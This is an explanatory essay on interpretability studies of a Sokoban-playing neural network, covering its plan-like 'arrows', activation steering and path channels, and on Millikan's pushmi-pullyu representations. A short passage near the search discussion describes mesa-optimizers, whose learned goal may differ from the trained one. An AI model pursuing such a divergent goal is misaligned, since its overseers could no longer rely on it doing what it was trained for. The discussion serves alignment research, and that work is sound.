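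The arrows also predict moves far in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the hardest set of standard levels, which an agent cannot solve by always pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target. They gave each probe all three layers together and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, which is longer than the 30-step median solution of an ordinary training level.

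A network doesn't need memory to have arrows like these. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet, which, like Leela, computes everything afresh from each board. The box probe reached an F1 of 84.5% and predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Unlike the arrows in the network with memory, the ResNet's arrows did not improve from one step to the next, because it cannot build on what it computed before.

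Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no agent on the board. Nothing can move in such a level, so the correct label for every square is "never". In the examples they show, the probe still finds routes that lead boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the routes later disappeared entirely. The result calls for caution because the network never saw such boards in training, but it suggests that the network forms routes for boxes in response to the layout of the level, even when no push will follow.

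### Time to think

If the arrows are a plan that the network is still working out, they should change while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. The network updates three times per step, so this gave it 15 extra updates, or "ticks". The macro F1 of both probes rose over these ticks in all three layers.

The rising score means that the arrows come to agree more closely with what the agent later does. Bush and colleagues take it to mean that the plan gets better, but an agent that carried out a terrible plan would also score well. Evidence that the plan improves has to come from how well the agent plays.

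They did this with levels built around a trap. The agent starts beside a box, which is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. A second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, making the level impossible to finish. The agent solved at least half of these levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the examples with long corridors, the arrows first show the agent making the greedy push. While the agent waits, a path grows back from the far end. Once the path reaches the entrance, the arrows change to show the agent pushing the near box out of the way.

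Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in standard levels. Six thinking steps raised their agent's success on medium levels by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get that time. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate dipped slightly.

The arrows and the benefit from waiting also appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and trained new probes for each copy because the labels depend on how that copy behaves. They counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. The copies with more readable arrows gained more from waiting. Almost everything about a network improves early in training, so this correlation is weak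 evidence by itself. In a more specific comparison, the copies whose arrows improved most over the 15 ticks also tended to gain the most from waiting.

An agent that benefits from waiting has a reason to wait even when it isn't forced to. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle back to the same square without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points, so this "pacing" only lowers the reward unless the extra time helps the agent. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps of an episode.

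They suspected that pacing gives the network time to complete its plan. On the hard levels, the box probe's F1 was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching moments in other episodes, so the agent tended to pace when its arrows were poor. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 elsewhere. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more these agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time they spent on both stayed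 about the same.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate, apart from a small share of accidental cycles. The experiments support the claim that training rewards pacing because it gives the network more time to plan. They don't show that the network represents that it is stalling. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in the middle of a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes".

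None of this proves that the arrows make the agent play better. Extra time could improve some other computation that chooses the actions, with the arrows improving as a by-product. To rule that out, the researchers had to change the arrows directly.

### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent has to walk to the part of the board where the boxes are. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes stand next to targets and the agent has to push a fourth one further. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route in both. The researchers tried to make it take the long one by adding the probe's vectors to the activations. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent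 had made the move there.

They ran this on 200 levels of each type, made up of 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections each. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The rates below are separate averages for five trained probes and for five untrained ("random") probes used as a control.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
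| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, with success rates around 30% in most cases. For the agent's route, the standard deviation over the five random probes was close to or larger than the average, so some of these vectors must have worked often and others hardly at all. The random vectors probably succeeded because the levels offer only two routes, so an edit that disrupts the short one leaves the agent with the long one. The clearest evidence for steering a box therefore comes from layer 3, where the trained vectors worked in 80.6% of attempts and the random ones almost never.

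Bush and colleagues had less success when they left out the "never" part and marked only the start of the long route. The drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's. This suggests that much of the effect in the Agent-Shortcut levels came from closing the short route, whereas marking a box direction does more by itself to make the box move that way.

Bush and colleagues could also make the agent play better, which is useful evidence because damage to a network often makes its play worse, just as sending the agent on a detour does. They built 200 more levels with the corridor trap, and their agent solved none of them without thinking steps. One kind of edit marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto on its way in, and another marked the near box to be pushed out of the way. Both kinds could get the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed, still without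 thinking steps.

The edit to the entrance is especially informative because it adds nothing about the box. The agent still has to push the near box somewhere, and after the edit it pushes the box out of the way. The network has adjusted one future movement to fit another that the experimenters wrote in. In layer 2, marking the entrance worked very well, while marking the box worked no better than random vectors. In layer 3, marking the box worked much better than marking the entrance. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

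### Predicting more than they control

Handcrafted levels make steering easy, since the agent has a second route that also works. Taufeeque and colleagues tried single edits on the hard levels, where one wrong push can ruin everything. They also edited the activations more precisely. Bush and colleagues had added a probe's vector to whatever was there, so the effect depended on how strongly the network already represented the direction. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that raises the score for the desired direction to a fixed value *α*. If *h* stands for the activations and *p* for the probe's weights, the new activations are

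*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖².

The score of *h*′ is then *α*, or its original value if that was higher. They also set the scores of the other classes to zero, so that the square no longer indicated two directions.

Besides the two direction probes, the experiments included one that marks the box the agent will move next and one that marks the target it will fill next. The "causal effect" in the table is the share of edits after which the agent did what the edited activations indicated.

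| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1) | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps and gives slightly less control over the agent. Both read information that is clearly in the network, but changing that information at one square rarely changes what the agent does. The network may derive this information from its plan for the boxes, in which case changing it would not change the plan. Only the probe for the directions of box pushes both predicts well and gives substantial control.

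The 7.1% for the agent's steps is far below the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues report for the agent's route, but the two experiments tested different changes. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, both routes lead to the same boxes, so the plan for the boxes favours neither, and the edits blocked the whole short route at every step. On a hard level, the next push usually determines where the agent has to stand, and changing one arrow for the agent leaves the plan for the boxes unchanged.

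Taufeeque and colleagues found some support for this in small levels of their own. In one, the agent could reach its only box by two equally good paths. Without intervention, it took three steps to the right, turned around and went left. When they marked the right-hand path at the first step, it took that path without turning back. Where many paths were open, the box arrows guided the agent better than the agent arrows did. The researchers conclude that the network prioritizes the box arrows and uses the agent arrows as secondary guidance. The box arrows are therefore the stronger candidates for plan states that act as instructions.

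Even for boxes, an edit on a hard level works only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box edits seemed to fail when they would have led to an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the rest of the route required moving it away again, which is impossible without pulling. To allow for this, they introduced the best-case figure, for which they tried the three other directions in which a box could leave a square and counted the square as a success if the agent obeyed at least one without causing such a deadlock.

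The rise from 49.3% to 82.5% is weaker evidence than it seems, because three attempts give more chances to succeed than one. If each had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time. The same calculation gives about 20% for the agent's steps, close to the reported 20.7%. Repeated tries would therefore produce roughly these best-case figures, whatever makes the individual edits fail. The evidence that deadlocks are to blame comes from examining particular cases.

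If the deadlock account is right, it still has two possible explanations. The network may work out where the redirected push would lead and reject it. That would be a form of the evaluation that Bush and colleagues require of a planner, and the edited arrow would be more like a proposal than an order. Alternatively, as Taufeeque and colleagues suggest, the network may have malfunctioned because it had contradictory information about the same box. They changed the arrow at a single square, while the neighbouring squares still carried the old route. They give the same explanation for why the agent usually returns to a better plan once they stop editing.

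If the second explanation is correct, changing several squares of a route together should help. Bush and colleagues tried changing up to three squares along the long route in their handcrafted levels. With weak edits, marking more squares made the agent more likely to take that route, which fits the idea that neighbouring arrows support each other. With strong edits, marking more squares made it less likely, probably because the activations no longer resembled anything from training. But the long route in those levels did solve the puzzle, so the experiment cannot show what the network would do with a complete, consistent route that ends in a deadlock.

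## How does the Sokoban network build and settle a plan?

A probe shows which arrows the network holds at a given moment, but not how it arrived at them or why it sometimes drops an arrow that an experimenter has written in. In their path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore examined the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how one set of activations leads to the next. The weights are the same on every level, so an explanation based on them should also hold on levels that the experimenter hasn't examined.

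They found that the network stores its arrows in separate channels. If a square is highly active in a "right" channel, a box that reaches that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, they counted 59 as path channels. Each direction of box push has three to six channels of its own, and the rest mark the agent's steps or mix several directions. To check these labels, they tried to predict each channel's activity from the board and the agent's later moves. For the box channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 66%, compared with 21% when they used the board alone.

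In their earlier probing study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful combinations of activations, and every feature they could interpret was already present in a single channel. In the path-channel study, they accept that some of the earlier probes had causal effects, but say that the earlier analyses mostly observed the probes and the agent rather than finding the mechanism.

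### One box and two routes

A made-up level shows how the parts of the mechanism work together. A box stands in the upper left of a room, and its target is three squares to the right and two squares down. A block of wall in the middle leaves two routes, each five pushes long. The agent can push the box along the top and then down, or down the left side and then along the bottom. At first, another piece of wall blocks the top route two squares to the right of the box.

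The network starts building its plan from both the box and the target. Its encoder kernels, small grids of weights applied across the picture of the board, respond to a box or a target a few squares away. In the "right" channels, they activate squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. In the "down" channels, they activate squares below a box and above a target. So in this level, short runs of arrows lead right and down from the box, and others lead to the target from the left and above.

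Extension kernels then lengthen these runs at each update. Let *r* and *d* be the activity of a "right" and a "down" channel, with columns *x* counted from the left and rows *y* from the top. Without the other two directions, and without the gates through which the network passes these sums, the update of the "right" channel looks roughly like this:

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) + *a* · *r*(*x* − 1, *y*) + *b* · *r*(*x* + 1, *y*) + *c* · [*d*(*x*, *y* − 1) + *d*(*x* + 1, *y*)] − *e* · *d*(*x*, *y*)

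Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* are positive weights, and *s* is what the board contributes at that square.

The *a* term extends a run forward from the box. If a box goes right from one square, this term makes it continue right from the next. The *b* term extends a run backward from the target. If a box is to go right from a square, it can get there by going right from the square before it. The *c* term joins pushes to the right with pushes down, which allows the route to turn. In the trained network, the weights for going straight are much larger than those for turning, so the route usually turns only where it cannot continue straight.

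Each update moves information by one square, but the network makes nine updates per step and has copies of each arrow in several layers, so plans grow by more than one square per step. On a level of 20 by 20 squares, the runs of arrows extended seven to ten squares from the box and from the target within four steps.

Walls affect the plan through *s*, which is negative at wall squares. It is also negative at targets, but there it only cancels activity that would otherwise spread past the end of the run. At a wall, the total falls below zero, and the extension kernels spread this negative value just as they spread positive ones. In the example, the "right" arrows from the box run into the extra wall. The *b* term carries the wall's negative value back along the run until the "right" arrow on the box's own square fades. The "down" arrow on that square remains, and the run down the left side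 joins the run that has extended back from the target along the bottom.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of backtracking on the 20-by-20 level. A run growing back from the target went straight on at a fork, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back to the fork and weakened the arrow for the failed route, so the alternative became active and connected with the run from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the backtracking stopped and the network produced a route straight through the wall.

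They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when an arrow next to a square with a negative value had lost more than half its strength in one step. Forcing that value to be positive saved the arrow in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for imminent ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the channels for imminent moves also help to prevent deadlocks and choose between routes, and that many of the arrows there had therefore faded for reasons other than backtracking. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the test without these cases.

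The *e* term matters when the extra wall is removed and both routes work. "Right" and "down" arrows on the same square weaken each other, so a small lead for one of them grows until the other disappears. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all. They built a level with two equally good routes for a box and found that both were about equally active at first, but the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within two steps. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network could no longer settle on one.

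### From arrows to an action

The winning arrows show where the box should go, but the network has to output a step for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it. A set of kernels therefore copies each "down" arrow for a box into a "down" channel for the agent, one square higher. The agent's channels also have their own extension kernels, which build the path from the agent to the box.

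This gives the network a complete route for the agent, but it needs only the first step to choose the next action. Four "grid-next-action" channels, one per direction, pick out the arrow on the agent's current square. The network then takes the highest value in each channel and spreads it across a matching "pooled-next-action" channel, where the final layers read the action. Taufeeque and colleagues edited both kinds of channel at arbitrary moments to make the agent take a randomly chosen action, and report that these edits controlled the next action very reliably.

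After each move, the network receives a new picture of the board. The kernels that detect the agent and the boxes have the opposite sign to the arrows, so they delete the arrow for the move just made. The plan therefore gets shorter as the agent carries it out, and a deleted arrow leaves no record of the move in its channel.

### Two boxes that cross the same square

Suppose the agent has to push one box right from a square and, much later, push another box down from the same square. The arrows for both pushes are correct, but if they competed under winner-takes-all, one would delete the other.

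The network avoids this by keeping separate channels for different time horizons. Short-term channels mark moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels mark those about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Only the short-term channels compete. While the first box is still waiting, the short-term "right" channel is active at the square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, but the later push remains stored in a long-term "down" channel. When the agent pushes the first box, the new board input clears the "right" activation and the suppression ends. The "down" activation then passes from the long-term channel into the short-term one, where it can affect what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this transfer by averaging the inputs to a short-term "down" channel over squares where a box was pushed right and a push down followed later.

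The network can hold two pushes for the same square and keep them in the right order. The probes of Bush and colleagues could not have shown this, because their label for each square gives only the next push from it. The arrow for the second push becomes active when the arrow for the first disappears, rather than at a particular step.

The two kinds of channel also differ in how directly they control behaviour. An arrow in a short-term channel is close to producing a step, while an arrow in a long-term channel may not affect the agent for dozens of steps. Until then, the long-term arrow is information that the network stores for later.

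### Tests of the whole account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network depends on the path channels, because an explanation that fits a few selected levels could still miss most of what the network does. When they erased what all 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of medium-difficulty levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

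The first group's larger size doesn't explain the whole difference, because the fall was still 41.3% when the researchers picked 37 path channels at random. Stored arrows therefore matter much more than the rest of what the network remembers. The network can still solve many levels without them, presumably because it can work out enough of the plan again from the current board.

A more ambitious test was to repair a failure using this account. The network trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares. It can play larger ones if a small probe replaces its output layers, but it fails on some that look easy. For example, it solves a zigzag corridor only up to 15 by 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in the probing study that no amount of thinking time helped beyond that size. The path-channel study attributes this to the arrows, which get weaker as a run grows and fade out after 10 to 15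 squares.

If that is right, stronger kernels should help where extra time did not. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. It also solved the level with the backtracking at 40 by 40, up from 20 by 20. But with a factor of 1.4, the arrows on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack.

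The success supports the diagnosis that the signal fades with distance. It is weaker evidence that the path channels alone are responsible, because the researchers strengthened all the hidden state's kernels, and strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

To check whether the mechanism was specific to one network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points and searched them automatically for channels that predict future moves. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels. The researchers report signs of winner-takes-all in most of the networks. The search found an average of 33 planning channels per network, close to the 38 reported for the original network in the same comparison. Both figures are well below the 59 path channels, probably because they leave out many channels that mix several directions.

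The researchers also checked when the competition between directions develops in training. For each saved copy of the network, they took the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves (*self*) and to those of other directions (*cross*), and calculated

(*self* − *cross*) / (|*self*| + |*cross*|).

This measure rose from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. It equals +1 as soon as *self* is positive and *cross* is negative, however small they are, so its quick rise shows only when the weights acquired the right signs. Their size continued to grow long afterwards.

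### A transition model and something like a value function

Planning programs usually contain a transition model, which gives the position that an action leads to. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network learned part of one in training, because its extension kernels encode how each action changes a position. For example, the kernel that turns "right" at one square into activity one square further right encodes that a box pushed right moves one square right. The negative values at walls encode that boxes cannot pass through them. Together, the kernels and these negative values restrict the network mostly to routes that a box could take.

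The kernels describe only how a single box or the agent moves from square to square. They don't produce the full board position after a push, as a program that simulates future positions would.

Planning programs also have a value function, which estimates how good a position or plan is so that the program can choose between plans. Taufeeque and colleagues see something similar in the strength of the arrows. A run that starts from a target passes activity along the route, while a wall passes back negative values, so a strong arrow indicates that the route beyond it is promising. Winner-takes-all then favours the stronger arrow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe this more cautiously as "sort of a value function" in their 2026 conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

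One experiment shows what this quantity leaves out. The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, each without its last two squares. The network completed both, but the longer route arrived with more activity and suppressed the shorter one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the shorter one won.

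The network settles on whichever route connects first, or on the more strongly connected one if both connect at the same time. The arrows don't measure a route's length, even though the agent loses 0.1 points of reward with every step. But because runs grow square by square, the network normally settles on the shorter route, so the agent seldom loses extra reward.

The value head gives one estimate for the whole board. In the probing study, Taufeeque and colleagues could recover that estimate almost perfectly with a probe that used each channel's average over the grid. They suggested that the probe was in effect counting the squares the agent would still step on, which almost determines the future reward. The path-channel study similarly proposes that the value head itself probably counts the active squares in the path channels.

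This proposal is compatible with the finding that the arrows compete without regard to route length. The network could first settle on a route and then estimate the reward from the number of active squares, which is roughly the length of the remaining route. If the proposal is right, the same arrows guide the agent and provide evidence about how the game will go. It remains a conjecture because the support for it is a correlation. A direct test would be to add arrows that the agent will not follow and check whether the estimated reward falls.

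### Does the network search?

In an early version of the probing study, Taufeeque and colleagues said that the evidence, above all the benefit of thinking time, strongly suggested that the network uses a search algorithm. But they had found no sign that it held several plans at once, and nothing that could choose between them. A revised version instead lists the lack of explicit search among its findings, with low confidence.

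That finding rests largely on two results. First, probes that tried to read the value head's estimate at each square found no pattern of separate values for different plans, which might have been visible if the network evaluated several. Second, the thinking time the network needed on a level correlated only weakly with the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search program that examines the most promising-looking positions first. If the network worked in a similar way, levels on which A\* has to examine many positions should also need more thinking time.

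Neither result is strong evidence against search in general. The probes tested for the value head's output, but the path-channel study locates the comparison in the strength of competing arrows, which need not resemble that output. A weak correlation with A\* suggests only that the network doesn't explore in the same order. A program that grows routes from both ends at once could easily have difficulty with levels that are easy for A\*.

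The later evidence is more direct and includes what the earlier study had looked for but not found. On the level with two equal routes, the network held both at once, and the researchers could stop it from choosing between them by removing particular kernels. If search means generating several candidates, comparing them and selecting one, the network searches, at least when it chooses a route for a box.

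It is less clear whether the network meets the probing study's stricter definition, under which a search algorithm must evaluate plans by their predicted outcomes. The strength of an arrow reflects whether a route is blocked and whether it reaches a target, which are facts about outcomes. But the experiment with the long and the short route shows that the network can pick the worse of two routes that both work. This alone does not disqualify it, because breadth-first search, a textbook method, also stops at the first route that reaches the goal and never scores the alternatives. Unlike the network, though, breadth-first search is guaranteed to find the shortest route first.

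Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, which they define as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer, here the training process that adjusted its weights. They credit the idea to Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who described it in 2019. Mesa-optimizers matter in AI safety because the goal such a system has learned may differ from the one it was trained for. The path-channel study gives the network's indifference to length as a harmless example of such a difference.

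Whether the claim holds depends on what "optimizes" means. In the slides, optimization and search both mean an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The evidence supports this for the route of a single box, where the criterion is the strength of the arrows. But a Sokoban level has four boxes, and most of the difficulty is in moving them in an order that keeps them from blocking each other. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change which plan the network chooses.

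The studies also haven't shown that the network compares complete solutions for all four boxes. In one level from the probing study, the agent repeatedly tries to put two boxes on the same target. Each box has a sensible route to that target, so a mechanism that selects routes box by box could easily produce this behaviour, whereas a search over complete solutions should have rejected any plan that sends both boxes there.

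## What is a pushmi-pullyu representation?

If the Sokoban network's arrows both guide the agent and inform its value head, they have the two roles that Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations combine. She named these representations after an animal in the *Doctor Dolittle* stories that has a head at each end. Whether a state qualifies depends on her theory of content, which starts from biological functions. Carrying information and affecting behaviour is not enough, since nearly everything in a brain or a network does both.

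### Proper functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. Millikan explains the difference by history. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is what earlier things of that type did that explains why more of them keep being produced. Animals with hearts survived because their hearts pumped blood, and the noise did not help.

Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford quote a more exact version in their *Introduction* (2013) to a volume of essays on her work. An item has the function *F* if it meets either of these conditions:

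1. It is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy, and it exists partly because those items did *F*.
2. It is the product of a device that itself has the function *F*, and that normally performs *F* by producing items like this one.

Millikan calls functions that meet condition 1 "direct" and those that meet condition 2 "derived". The mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has the direct function of matching the skin to its surroundings, which hides the animal from predators. On an unusual background, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but that pattern still has the derived function of hiding the chameleon. In the same way, a thought can have a function even if nobody has had it before or if it depends on learning. A plan state for a new Sokoban level would also need a derived function, because that exact pattern of activations has probably never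 occurred before.

An item can have a function that it seldom performs. Most sperm never meet an egg, and the eyeblink reflex often occurs when nothing is about to enter the eye. The philosopher Robert Cummins, by contrast, defined a part's function as what it contributes to the larger system. Ablation measures function in this sense, since it shows what a channel contributes now. Finding out what the channel is supposed to do also requires knowing why training produced and kept it.

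### How a representation gets its content

In Millikan's theory, a representation stands between a producer, the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. The producer is the mechanism that makes the first beaver slap, and the consumer is the mechanism that makes the others respond. The two mechanisms evolved together, and each normally depends on the other to perform its function.

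Both mechanisms can also be inside one animal. *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Artiga, 2014) gives the example of the red-backed salamander, which searches less for food when it smells a snake. An internal state connects the mechanism that detects the smell with the one that reduces the search. "Teleosemantics" is the name for theories that derive content from functions in this way.

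The producer and consumer of a representation need not be separate parts. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed to evidence that a rat's internal map may have no separate consumer. Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan accepts this and holds that producer and consumer can share components and do several jobs at once. This helps in applying the idea to the DRC, where the same kernels use the arrows from one update to compute those of the next.

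Millikan works out what the slap describes by asking which conditions the consumer's response needed in order to succeed. Taking cover takes a beaver time and energy, and in the past it helped only when there was danger, so the slap represents danger. The conditions that matter are those that a minimal explanation of past successes must include. She calls them "Normal" conditions, with a capital letter because they need not be common. Even if most slaps were false alarms, danger would still explain why the response survived.

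The beavers also needed oxygen to flee, but the slap does not represent oxygen, because the time and place of a slap are supposed to vary with those of the danger, while the oxygen stays the same. Honeybee dances show this more clearly because they have many forms. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle and length of its movements vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The watching bees reach the nectar in the normal way only if its location corresponds to the dance according to the right rule.

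A directive representation also depends on such a rule, but here the rule connects the representation with what it is supposed to bring about. A state of the motor cortex, for example, has the function of getting the limbs into a certain position, and a different state should produce a different position. Millikan does not use the following notation, but it puts the two definitions side by side. Let *r* be one of the forms that a representation can take:

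- Descriptive content: the consumer's use of *r* succeeds in the normal way only if *f*(*r*) is the case.
- Directive content: *r* has the function of guiding the consumer so that it brings about *g*(*r*).

So *f*(*r*) is a truth condition and *g*(*r*) is a satisfaction condition. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet has only a truth condition. Its owner may use it to stay dry or to conclude that a friend has returned the umbrella, but either way the belief can work properly only if the umbrella is there. A desire has only a satisfaction condition. Most desires may go unfulfilled, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can never be fulfilled. They are still directives, because desires exist as a type thanks to the occasions when they led to their own fulfilment.

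Content therefore depends on how a representation functions. Millikan rejects the idea that a representation first has a neutral content, to which an attitude of believing or commanding is then added. A single representation that has a descriptive and a directive role at the same time can thus have two contents, *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*).

### Signals that describe and direct at once

Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes when she has found food. Millikan assumes that selection favoured the call only because it makes the chicks come and eat. The call is therefore a directive to come and eat. Coming to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food where she calls, so the call also has the descriptive content that there is food there.

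Either of these contents can fail without the other. If the hen calls where there is no food and the chicks come anyway, they have fulfilled a false call. If there is food and the chicks stay where they are, the call is true but unfulfilled.

A bee's dance likewise describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to go there. Millikan mentions evidence that the dance first causes the watching bees to mark the place on an internal map. If a bee only ever uses such a mark to fly to the place and collect nectar, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR) too. Bees ignore a dance that puts the nectar where they have previously found a large body of water, so a PPR can be directly connected to action without producing the action every time. The Sokoban agents seemed to do something similar when they disregarded edited arrows that would have led to a deadlock.

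Millikan extends the idea to perception. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive their surroundings partly as opportunities for action, such as a gap to pass through or something to grasp. Millikan suggests that such a percept both describes how things are arranged and directs possible movements. She calls it directive because there would be no point in representing what an animal can do unless this sometimes led the animal to do it. The percept is tied to action much more loosely than the hen's call is, because the same view of a room can lead to many different actions.

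### Why a PPR is not a conjunction

Millikan denies that a PPR is a conjunction of two messages. On her view, the hen's call does not join one message about food to another about what to do. Her reason concerns what a chick would need to use such messages separately.

If the chick represents facts and goals separately, it needs both the fact that there is food by the hen and a goal, such as eating, before it can act. It also has to make a practical inference from the two: it wants to eat, there is food by the hen, so it will go to the hen. An animal can therefore benefit from purely descriptive and purely directive representations only if it can already combine them.

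With a PPR, the chick can skip this step. The food determines where the hen calls, and the place of the call determines where the chick goes. The chick doesn't need to be able to store facts it can't use yet, or keep goals it doesn't yet know how to reach. Millikan therefore considers PPRs more primitive than beliefs and desires, and expects that they evolved first.

Unlike a PPR, a conjunction also has parts that a system can use separately. Someone who believes that it is raining and that the shops are shut can conclude from the first half alone that the washing will get wet. If a chick could do the same, it might remember where the food was and later use this to predict where the other chicks had gone. It would then be using a separate description of the food, which could not be a PPR. So one way to test for a conjunction is to check whether the system ever uses one content without the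 other.

A system needs the capacity for inference to have purely descriptive thoughts, but it is less clear whether it also needs language. In *Reply to Alison Springle*, Millikan (2025) writes that she is no longer sure of any argument that language is necessary, although she thinks it helps such thought enormously. A game network's lack of language therefore does not show that it has only PPRs.

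### Intentions

The plan states of the two game networks are more like human intentions than animal calls. Millikan has two reasons for thinking that intentions describe as well as direct. One is the common assumption that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that they will do it. This assumption is open to doubt, because people sometimes intend to finish a task by Friday without being confident that they will.

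Her other argument is that using one representation both to guide action and to describe the future is simpler than using two. Suppose a woman's brain already represents what she is definitely going to do on Friday, because it needs that representation to guide her. She has to take this into account when she decides what else she can do that day. Evolution could have given her a second representation with the same content for that purpose, but it would take up space and require additional mechanisms.

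This is speculation about what evolution would have done, and Millikan presents it as a reason to expect PPRs rather than as proof. On this account, an intention is descriptive only if the person whose action it guides also uses it as information about what will happen, for example when she makes other plans.

Intentions differ from the hen's call in two ways. First, the call adapts behaviour to the present surroundings, while an intention starts from a goal and represents a future that fits it. Second, the two contents of an intention are the same. If *r* is the intention to go shopping on Friday, both *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) are that the person goes shopping on Friday. So an observer cannot tell the two contents apart by finding a case where one condition holds and the other doesn't.

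Intentions also show that a PPR may be part of a mind that reasons a great deal. A person may form an intention through practical inference and then use it in further planning. That planning uses the whole intention. It can't use one half alone, as it could with a conjunction, because the intention's descriptive and directive contents coincide. Millikan claims only that an intention, once formed, can guide the action without first combining with a desire to carry it out.

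Millikan finds the same directness in strict orders. When an officer announces that a soldier "will report" at six in the morning, the sentence is phrased as a description but works as an order. It gives the soldier the intention to report without the soldier first deciding whether to.

Millikan also cites neuroscience that may support the idea that one state can both describe and direct. Some cells in a monkey's premotor cortex are active both when the monkey is about to grasp something in a particular way and when it sees another monkey do so. The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod found that imagining a movement and performing it involve some of the same brain areas, and suggested that the brain stops imagined movements from being carried out by blocking the usual connections to the motor pathways. These findings show that representing an action and preparing it can involve the same cells or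 brain areas, but not that a single state both describes and directs.

### Social norms

Millikan's other main example from human thought is how people understand what one does in their society. Children learn that "we" don't eat peas with our fingers, and adults know what a teacher does in class or what the chair does at a meeting. She proposes that people mostly grasp such norms through representations that describe and prescribe at the same time, so they both expect others to follow the norms and do so themselves, without reasoning from what is usual to what they ought to do.

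The function of these representations is to coordinate behavior. Driving on the right benefits a driver only if others do it too, so drivers need to know both what to do and what to expect. People also pass on norms that coordinate nothing, such as the rule about peas. Millikan regards such norms as a mostly harmless side effect of the same mechanism. She accepts that people can separate a norm's descriptive and prescriptive sides when they reflect on it.

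When a chair announces that the meeting will now come to order, everyone there forms an intention about their own behaviour and an expectation about everyone else's. A line of play in chess is similar, because a player chooses the first and third moves but can only expect the second. Unlike the people at the meeting, the opponent is not trying to cooperate.

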